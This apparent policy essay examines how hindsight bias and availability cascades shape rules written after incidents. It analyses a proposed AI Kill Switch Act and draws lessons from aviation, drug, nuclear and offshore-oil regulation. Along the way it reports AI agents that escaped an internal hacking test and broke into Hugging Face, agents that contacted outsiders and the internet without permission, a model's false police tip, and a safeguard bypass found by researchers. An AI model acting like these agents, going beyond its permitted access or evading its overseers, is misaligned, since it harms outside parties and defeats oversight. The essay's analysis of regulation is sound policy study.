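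Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication register entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect size of d = 0.60, and two failures. The failures may come from a single Brazilian project, since their summaries are nearly identical. The fuller account, a preprint called *Hindsight Bias*, reports no significant difference among 431 participants and a pooled d of 0.12. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend heavily on the task.

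A related mistake is outcome bias, where people judge the quality of a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 American undergraduates 15 medical cases. In one, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students had all the relevant information the physician had, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They still rated decisions that ended well 0.70 points higher, on average, on a scale from −3 to 3.

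Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a large effect (d between 0.77 and 1.1). The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. The evidence is less consistent for moral judgements. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm that chance outcomes change how ethical a decision seems.

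Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) reports the experiment closest to a legislator's position. In it, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year.

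Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood. Others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after one.

| Group | Students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 25 | 24% |
| After the flood | 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

The warning made almost no difference, even though the judge also asked the third group to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The experiment is limited because the students decided alone, and because a trial may invite them to blame somebody in a way that a planning hearing doesn't. But *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports a similar bias in professional judges, though it describes the earlier evidence on judges as sparse and inconsistent.

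Someone who wants to learn from incidents could reply that it was the students at the planning hearing who misjudged the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. Nobody knows the true chance of a flood at an imaginary bridge, so the experiment can't show which group was right. If a legislature ignored escaping agents before July 2026 and worried about them afterwards, its mistake may have been ignoring them earlier.

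An incident can also be evidence about probability. Fischhoff points out that someone who has seen several very similar wars may properly revise their estimate after another one. The roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that developers published between July and October therefore justify more concern than the attack on Hugging Face would alone, but not the belief that anyone competent would have predicted that attack. A regulator who believes this may also be overconfident about predicting the next attack. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes this danger as a surprise-free past leading to a future full of surprises.

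### How attention grows

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) explains how concern about one event can reinforce itself. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's appointment system and newspapers report it. Readers mention it to friends who know little about agents and treat the readers' worry as evidence of danger. Politicians who think the danger is small keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to patients. Their silence makes the concern look unanimous, and the newspapers then report on that too.

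Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Activists, companies and officials can start one deliberately or keep it going. One of their main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside an old chemical dump. They argue that public alarm there went far beyond the evidence of illness and helped produce an expensive national clean-up law in 1980. They accept that a cascade can be useful when it draws attention to a neglected danger.

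Examples like Love Canal show that a cascade can happen, but not how often a shocking event leads to a bad law. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, examines crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance and finds a much wider range of government responses, including tighter standards, reorganised agencies, new disclosure requirements and cosmetic changes that disguised inaction. The book recommends standing bodies of expert investigators to work out the causes of a crisis and suggest reforms.

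Politicians in a hurry often turn to an existing proposal, which may have been written for a different problem. Public attention may therefore be a better explanation of why a legislature acts than of what it passes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" that attack and by the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

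The attack gave the sponsors an occasion for the bill, but it probably did not shape the text. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The posted draft of the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. These companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day.

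The attack would have to pass every test in this table for the emergency power to apply.

| Test in the bill | Facts of the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices | The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, and an unreleased one | Probably met |
| The company offers the technology to third parties | OpenAI had released Sol but not the other model | Met for Sol |
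| The company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year | Sol came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025 | Depends on the reading |
| The system did one of four listed things, such as pursuing a goal its developer did not intend | The agents attacked a company that was not part of their task | Probably met |
| This happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | OpenAI was running an internal hacking test | Probably not met |

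The revenue test depends on what "such technology" means. If it means one model at a time, a developer's newest model is exempt until it has earned enough in a full calendar year, which can hardly be what the sponsors want. If it means all of a developer's large AI systems together, OpenAI almost certainly qualifies and might be covered for its unreleased model too.

The testing exclusion is a bigger obstacle. It covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A government lawyer could point out that the agents had left their controlled environment and that the break-in happened on Hugging Face's servers, which were not part of any test. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical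 event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, which is the more natural reading.

Even if the attack had met every legal test, the law would probably have applied too late. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, so its report would have been due around 3 August, three weeks after the main attack. The department could issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", so it could not act on a near miss. OpenAI could already stop its own tests but didn't, because the staff in charge did not understand what the agents were doing. A legal duty to maintain an off switch would not have helped them understand.

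The bill also fits the June dispute poorly. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do what they asked, and none of the bill's four listed events clearly covers a model that obeys its user. The sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, but their bill would probably not have given the government better authority to act in that case.

Some kind of testing exclusion makes sense, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report it every time they succeeded might test less. Congress could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the computers set aside for the test. The department couldn't make this change itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology every year, but not the definition of a covered incident.

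According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The article lists as an open question whether the bill would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

### The incidents nobody hears about

A legislature that studied every known AI incident would still have an unrepresentative sample. Most of these incidents became public because a developer chose to disclose them or a victim noticed them. A company will probably notice an agent that deletes its files but may not notice one that copies them.

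Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in a year, 50 that damage something and 50 in which they only copy data. Victims or developers notice 40 of the damaging incidents and five of the copying incidents. In the public record, damage then appears eight times as common as copying, when the two are equally common. A regulator who relied on that record would put too much effort into backups and too little into detecting theft.

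The sample also makes careful companies look bad. A developer that reads its agents' logs will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and if it publishes them, it may appear to have the more dangerous models. A rule that bases penalties on the number of disclosed incidents would then penalize the developer for checking its logs.

Investigators also rarely study what happened when nothing went wrong. Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policy decisions that turn out well. If 40 developers let their agents share a software server and agents escape at two of them, an inquiry into those two would probably recommend separate servers. But if agents also escape at two of another 40 developers that already use separate servers, the recommendation has no visible benefit. The inquiry could discover this only by looking at the other 78 developers, most of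 which have no incident to investigate.

A biased sample is still good enough for some purposes. One escape through a software server proves that such an escape is possible, and if closing the route is cheap, a regulator can reasonably require it at once. The regulator needs better data to decide which danger is most common, or whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

Compulsory reporting would help, although it can't reveal incidents that a developer has missed. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic information in companies' reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the department might learn much more than the public. Outside researchers would need at least summaries and totals to check the department's conclusions.

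### Drawing better lessons

Pooling near misses gives rule writers more cases and makes them less dependent on the most dramatic one. Near-miss reports should include how much each developer used its agents. A developer with 20 near misses in a million runs looks worse than one with two in 10,000, but its rate is only a tenth as high. Regulators also need to know how closely each developer was watching, because a low rate may mean that nobody was checking.

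Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by writing down other ways the events could have gone. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the methods that worked in earlier studies made people give reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them, whereas the students in their own study only had to imagine alternatives. Rules could require investigators of an escape to explain in writing why the same security weakness might have caused no harm, and which other weaknesses could have led to the same result.

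A regulator could also show experts a developer's original test plan, without telling them what happened, and ask what precautions they would have required. Most experts would recognise the case after a famous incident, so the regulator would do better to collect these opinions routinely, before tests begin. If few experts had asked for a precaution, the regulator would have a reason to hesitate before calling a developer negligent for leaving it out, though it could still require the precaution in future.

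The most direct check on a draft rule is to apply it to cases other than the one that prompted it. Suppose Congress replaced the bill's testing exclusion with this clause:

> A covered incident includes any act by which an AI system, whether or not the developer has released it, enters a computer without the computer owner's permission.

| Case | Covered? | What the drafter learns |
|---|---|---|
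| The attack on Hugging Face | Yes | The clause reaches the incident that prompted it |
| Anthropic's test machines, which spread a malicious package to 15 outside systems | Yes | The clause works even when the model thinks it is in a simulation |
| The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police | No | An agent can harm outsiders without breaking into anything |
| OpenAI's message board in May | Probably not | The clause misses an important warning |
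| A security firm's agent that breaks into a hospital's network at the hospital's request | No | The clause leaves legitimate work alone |

The drafter might respond by adding a duty to report when agents contact outsiders or reach the internet without permission, while keeping emergency orders for actual break-ins. The new version would also need testing, because anyone can adjust a rule until it fits five familiar cases. It would be better to set aside some of the known incidents at the start, write the rule from the rest, and then test it on those set aside.

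## What aviation, medicines, nuclear power and offshore oil show

Nobody can yet test a draft AI rule against more than a few months of serious incidents. Airlines, drug companies, nuclear plants and oil platforms have had accidents for decades, so their regulators have had time to see what the rules written afterwards achieved. We can compare those rules by asking what event preceded each one, what the rule depended on, whether it applied beyond that event, and what evidence there is that it worked.

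### Aviation

Evidence is easiest to find for commercial jets, because crashes are hard to hide and the number of flights is known. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* takes figures for the early years from Boeing. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, and a 60 per cent fall in the fatal accident rate between the last two decades. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), and Airbus, in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026), publish their own counts.

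| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | More than 35 | Boeing |
| 1969 | Fewer than 5 | Boeing |
| 1959–2025, average | 0.65 | Boeing |
| 2021–2025, average | 0.18 | IATA |
| 2025 | 0.09 | Airbus |

The rows are based on slightly different counts. IATA includes turboprops, while Airbus counts only Western-built jets with more than 40 seats. Neither manufacturer's total includes the worst accident of 2025, an Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Adding it would raise Airbus's figure for the year to about 0.11. Even so, the long-term fall is far too large to be explained by differences in counting.

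It is harder to say how much of the fall regulators caused. The rate dropped by more than 85 per cent in the first ten years of jet travel, before the United States had a national system for reporting near misses. Airbus credits technology and a positive safety culture. It reports about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation of jets, roughly a third of the rate for the generation before. Airbus sells new jets, so it has reason to favour this explanation. Regulators also required some of the technology. From the mid-1970s, for example, the FAA made large airliners carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

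#### Investigators who can't make rules

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause and recommends changes. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can turn a recommendation into a rule, and it may refuse, though the government has to reply within 90 days. In the mid-1970s, Congress separated the Board from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Investigators sometimes have to conclude that the FAA's own rules or inspectors were at fault, which is easier when they don't work for the same department. Lawyers can't use the Board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have one less reason to keep quiet.

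METR's team had much less freedom at OpenAI, where it had agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked.

#### Near misses

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, notes that a United Airlines crew had been through a similar incident six weeks earlier. The United pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

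The FAA opened a reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the recipient, presumably because it could also suspend a pilot's licence. The union wanted NASA to collect the reports instead, and NASA began doing so in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can use it too.

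A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can send NASA a report within ten days, and NASA removes her name before sharing what it has learned. If the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, it can still record a violation, but it will normally waive the penalty. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, committed a crime or caused an accident.

By July 2016 NASA had collected more than 1.3 million reports. This suggests that people in aviation trust the system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. Individual airlines have copied the idea. NASA's *ASRS* describes programmes in which pilots report mistakes to their employer and the FAA gives them limited immunity from discipline.

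#### One type of aircraft at a time

The FAA deals with a fault in a particular design by issuing an airworthiness directive. It must first find that an aircraft, engine or part is unsafe and that others of the same design probably have or will develop the same fault. Nobody may then fly the affected aircraft without making the required fix. This kind of rule is almost purely incident-driven, and it works because an airline may own a hundred nearly identical aircraft, so a cracked bolt in one is good evidence about the rest.

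A safety directive can fail to prevent another accident if it is based on a poor diagnosis. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Nine days later the FAA issued a directive on how pilots should respond, but left the software in place while Boeing worked on a change. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

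Congress passed a much broader law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information about systems like the one on the MAX. It also limits how far the FAA can delegate approval of critical features to a manufacturer's employees, and penalises managers who put pressure on those employees. The law therefore covers future aircraft with quite different faults. Few completely new airliners have gone through certification since, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts, a factory mistake that a law about approving designs was unlikely to prevent.

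### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* gives the death toll as 105.

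The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The law gave them only a trivial ground for seizing the drug. The company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

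A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years. The FDA credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through and reshaping its drug provisions. The 1938 Act required companies to show that any new drug was safe before they sold it, where a narrower law would have banned only diethylene glycol. It called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but didn't list them, and the science was still immature. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* cites an expert's 1951 estimate that 45 per cent of clinical trials still had no control group. The Act was also lenient in letting a company start selling if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

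#### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because the company had submitted too little safety data. A law that Congress had passed in response to a poisoned syrup therefore helped keep a very different dangerous drug out of American pharmacies. Cato Institute (2024) disputes how much credit the law deserves, because the FDA was still reviewing the drug and might eventually have approved it.

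But the law had allowed the company to give thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors as an experimental drug, and many patients didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertisements. After thalidomide became news, he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed it unanimously in October 1962. Some parts closely fitted the thalidomide case, such as the requirement that researchers get patients' informed consent and the end of the rule that let a company sell a drug if the FDA missed a deadline.

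The best-known part of the 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked. This did not address what went wrong with thalidomide, whose effectiveness as a sedative was not in dispute. The requirement came from Kefauver's hearings, and the disaster gave it enough support to pass. The law had very wide effects, but the Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers who claim that it would not have kept thalidomide off the market.

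The FDA also had to re-examine every drug it had approved since 1938, this time for evidence that the drug worked. Thirty panels of outside experts reviewed them. Courts blocked the agency's first attempts to remove ineffective drugs, so it defined in a regulation what counted as a well-controlled study. By the end of 1971 it had denied hearings to dozens of companies that requested them without evidence from such studies. The modern clinical trial, the most useful part of the law, therefore took shape several years after Congress voted.

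#### The cost of delay

Proving that a drug works takes time, and patients may die while they wait. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what patients lost. He found that companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict that about 41 a year would have appeared without the 1962 law, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. After subtracting the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he estimated that the law's net cost equalled a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

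Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that Peltzman's gap includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Researchers may have run out of easy discoveries, and advances in science may have made safety testing more expensive whatever the law required. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies, and one economist quoted in the paper thought the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Grabowski and his colleagues accept, however, that the decline was real and not confined to useless drugs.

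Britain can be compared with the United States because it had similar drug companies under different rules. Peltzman cites data showing that the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. A University of Rochester team, writing for the Cato Institute, looked at nine areas of medicine from 1962 to early 1979 and found that three to four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. American law therefore probably caused a substantial part of the delay, though not necessarily all of it.

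Neither count measures how many harmful drugs the law kept out, and Peltzman's paper deliberately leaves safety aside. Critics also fault the FDA for being too lenient. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes complaints, after recalls of drugs such as the painkiller Vioxx, that the industry's financial influence lets unsafe medicines reach the market.

Critics who find drug regulators too strict and critics who find them too lax may both be right, but about different diseases. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one. Regulators usually accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a trial will make an ineffective drug look effective. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the calculation supported a chance of 27.9 per cent.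 For prostate cancer, 2.5 per cent was too lenient. Because a single cut-off can be too strict for one risk and too lax for another, AI regulators have a good reason to set separate thresholds for hacking and for engineered diseases.

### Nuclear power

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a forecast of accident risk, before the worst accident at a plant it regulated. The Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the ways an accident could develop, estimated the probability of each failure involved, and multiplied the probabilities together.

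As an invented example, suppose a relief valve opens once in ten years at each reactor and sticks open one time in 50, and that one time in 100 when it sticks, the operators are so confused that they damage the core. That would happen about once in 50,000 years at any one reactor. If a poorly designed control panel led operators to make that mistake half the time, it would happen once in 1,000 years. A country with 70 reactors should then expect an accident about every 14 years instead of about every 700. The estimate depends heavily on how well analysts guess what operators will do.

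Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers thought the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. But the study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had mostly focused on.

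Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor contained too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo warning about it, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

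The NRC responded with a long list of new requirements that went far beyond stuck valves, covering operator training, control-room design, instruments and emergency planning. The requirements came quickly, and plant owners complained that they were rebuilding parts of their plants before anyone had worked out which changes mattered most.

In 1985 the NRC tightened its rule on "backfits", the changes it imposes on plants it has already licensed. Before requiring every plant to install another backup pump, for example, NRC staff must show that the pump would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant to fit it. They can skip this comparison if the pump is needed to bring a plant into line with an existing rule or to give the public adequate protection. A federal court objected that the rule might let costs influence what counted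 as adequate protection, so the NRC reissued it in 1988 to make clear that they could not.

In 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC used this exception to order American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators, which it treated as a matter of adequate protection. The backfit rule therefore slows improvements of doubtful value but still lets the regulator act on an obvious gap. Its critics worry about the cases in between, where the cost of a rare disaster is hard to estimate and the staff can't prove that a precaution is worth the money.

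No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. This is fairly weak evidence that the new rules worked. If the true chance of a meltdown were one in 4,000 per reactor per year, five times Rasmussen's estimate, there would be a 37 per cent chance of getting through 4,000 reactor-years without one. Regulators can learn more from smaller, more frequent events such as emergency shutdowns, which became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. The NRC doesn't deserve all the credit, because the industry also set up its own institute in 1979 to share operating experience and inspect plants.

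### Offshore oil

A government inspector visited Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, only weeks before it caught fire on 6 July 1988. Workers had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire, and 167 people died, many from smoke while they waited for rescue in the living quarters.

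Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, recommended better paperwork for valves. He also concluded that a regulator with detailed rules and a checklist would always miss some of the dangers on a particular platform, so he recommended that each operator be required to show that its own installation was safe. Britain adopted this requirement in regulations in 1992. Responsibility for regulating offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

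A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to operate. The British procedure has roughly six steps:

1. The operator identifies everything on the installation that could cause a major accident.
2. It estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it could kill.
3. It describes its precautions and argues that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that any further precaution would cost grossly more than the safety it would add.
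4. An independent verifier checks the equipment on which the argument relies.
5. The regulator examines the case, and the operator may not run the installation until the regulator accepts it.
6. The operator revises the case after major changes and reviews it at least every five years.

For example, an operator might claim that its crew could survive in the living quarters for an hour during a gas fire. It would have to show how long the walls would resist the heat, how it would keep smoke out, and how people would leave afterwards. These answers depend on the platform's layout, so no general rule could supply them.

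The United States relied on detailed rules for longer. Its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, specified, for example, how to test a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should seal a well in an emergency. The same agency leased out the seabed and collected the government's share of the revenue. On 20 April 2010 the BP well beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out, killing eleven people and spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The government then broke up the agency, required operators to write a safety management programme and have it audited, and in 2016 issued stricter rules on blowout preventers. Unlike British operators, American operators don't need the regulator to accept their programme before they start work.

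The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster found some evidence for the European approach. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The comparison is rough because weather, types of work and counting methods differ, and because the European figures include Norway, whose system is not the same as Britain's. Worker death rates may also be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. On the day of the blowout, executives were visiting the rig partly to celebrate seven years without a serious injury.

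A safety case can also be poorly argued and never read carefully. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document largely as paperwork. A developer writing a safety case for its own AI model would be similarly tempted to start from the conclusion it wants.

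### How far the rules reached

| Event | What the resulting rule depended on | Did it reach beyond the event? | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWA crash, 1974 | Any near miss that staff chose to report | Yes, to all of aviation | Heavy use; effect on crashes unproven |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Safety-critical systems on large airliners | Yes, but mostly to design | Too early to tell |
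| Elixir deaths, 1937 | Any new medicine | Yes; helped to block thalidomide | Good |
| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Any new medicine, its trials and its claimed benefit | Yes, very far | Better trials; disputed cost in delay |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Reactors, their operators and emergency plans | Yes | No later meltdown, which is weak evidence |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | The operator's argument about its own installation | Yes | Suggestive comparison with American waters |
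| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Safety programmes and specific equipment | Partly | Too few blowouts to judge |

These histories weaken the claim that rules written after a disaster deal only with that disaster. The broadest of these rules required companies to show that their product or installation was safe. But the cases are all famous, and nobody has a comparable list of disasters that led to narrow rules or to no rules at all.

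The four industries also missed warnings. The United crew survived their mistake six weeks before the TWA crash, and the operators at Davis-Besse recovered from theirs 18 months before Three Mile Island. In December 2009, a crew working for the Deepwater Horizon's owner narrowly controlled a similar blowout in the North Sea, but the lessons never reached the rig's crew in the Gulf. OpenAI's staff likewise saw signs in May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. A legislature borrowing only one idea from these industries could reasonably choose a duty to share such warnings with other companies.

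*Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) discusses applying NASA's model to other fields. AI engineers could file similar reports, but it would matter who received them. CAISSI belongs to the department that restricted Anthropic's models, so developers might trust it as little as pilots trusted the FAA in 1975. A body with no power over releases would probably receive more reports.

In 1937, inspectors had to use a labeling rule to act against a poisonous elixir, much as officials in June 2026 used export law against a suspected weakness in a chatbot's safeguards. In both cases the government had no law that addressed the danger directly. Everyone agreed that the elixir was deadly, but there was no such agreement about the danger from the chatbot.

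### Where the comparison with AI fails

An airliner may stay in service for 30 years, so a fix that takes 20 months still protects passengers for most of the plane's life. OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after its first partners got GPT-5.6, so a rule about one fault in GPT-5.6 could be obsolete before the comment period ended. But developers can repair a hosted model far faster than airlines can repair a fleet, because they only have to change the copies on their own servers. An AI equivalent of an airworthiness directive could take effect the day it was issued, unless the developer had published the model's weights.

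AI regulators also have far fewer comparable events. Boeing can calculate a trend from 2,219 accidents and nearly a billion departures, whereas AI developers had published about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by October. If they published 30 in one year and 20 in the next, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if nothing had become safer. Nobody outside the companies can turn the count into a rate. The 30 incidents are also less alike than 30 cracked bolts would be, because they involve different models, tools and tasks.

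Aviation's record is also weak evidence about misuse. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism and suicide from its accident figures, as is usual, so the table shows a fall in accidents caused by errors and broken machines. Attackers, unlike machines, adapt to rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators made airlines fit cockpit doors that a hijacker could not break down. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind such a door and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A rule against one jailbreak technique could similarly lead attackers to try another, and a detailed public report on the first technique might help them find the second. Anyone who collects near-miss reports about misuse would therefore have to keep some details confidential.

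The most serious difference is the possible size of the first accident. After the elixir deaths and Piper Alpha, governments could still investigate and legislate, but an engineered virus might kill millions before anyone could learn from it.

For a hazard like that, the useful precedents are the methods that can be applied before any accident. The developer of the invented model Heron could have to submit a safety case before selling it, covering hazards nobody has yet seen, such as help with a new pathogen. But Rasmussen's team had records of how often real pumps and valves failed, and reviewers still found its estimates too confident. An AI developer has no comparably reliable data for estimating the chance that a stranger will succeed with a model's help. The regulator would have to judge an argument that relied partly on guesswork, as the FDA did when clinical trials were still crude,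 and would sometimes delay a useful model.

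## Whether a later rule justifies the earlier action

The government and Anthropic still disagree about whether the Commerce Department should have restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and almost any standard for jailbreaks will imply that one of them was right. Congress did not have this problem when it rewrote American drug law in 1938, because nobody was still arguing that the FDA should have left the poisonous elixir on sale.

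A good rule can still be poor evidence that the action before it was justified. Officials in June had to decide using the law and evidence available that week. A standard from the following winter reflects what its writers believed after months of argument, and some of them had taken part in the dispute.

### How a rule comes to fit the case

The people who know most about a disputed action are usually the ones who took part in it, so they tend to help write the rule. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon's researchers found the bypass at the centre of the dispute, so it is helping to design a scale that people may use to grade its own discovery. On the government's side, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promise to cooperate on standards when he lifted the order. Kessler told the House hearing in July that he expected the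 government to write more rules on frontier model releases, according to S&P Global (2026).

The drafters already know how the disputed case scores when they choose a threshold. Suppose the government has suspended Heron, the invented hacking model, over a jailbreak that gets 55 points out of 100 on a new scale. The committee could reasonably set the threshold for suspension at 50, which would mean the government acted correctly, or at 60, which would mean it overreacted. A committee member may honestly prefer the number that suits her employer because she has spent months hearing the arguments for it. Hindsight bias may also make the danger seem more obvious than it was.

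Once the rule exists, people can cite it without mentioning that it came after the action. A minister defending Heron's suspension can say that the jailbreak exceeded the national standard, and listeners may not realise that officials wrote the standard afterwards. No official appears to have defended the June order this way yet, since there is no public rule to cite. But when Kessler presented the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards industry-wide standards, he was already describing them as the beginning of a policy.

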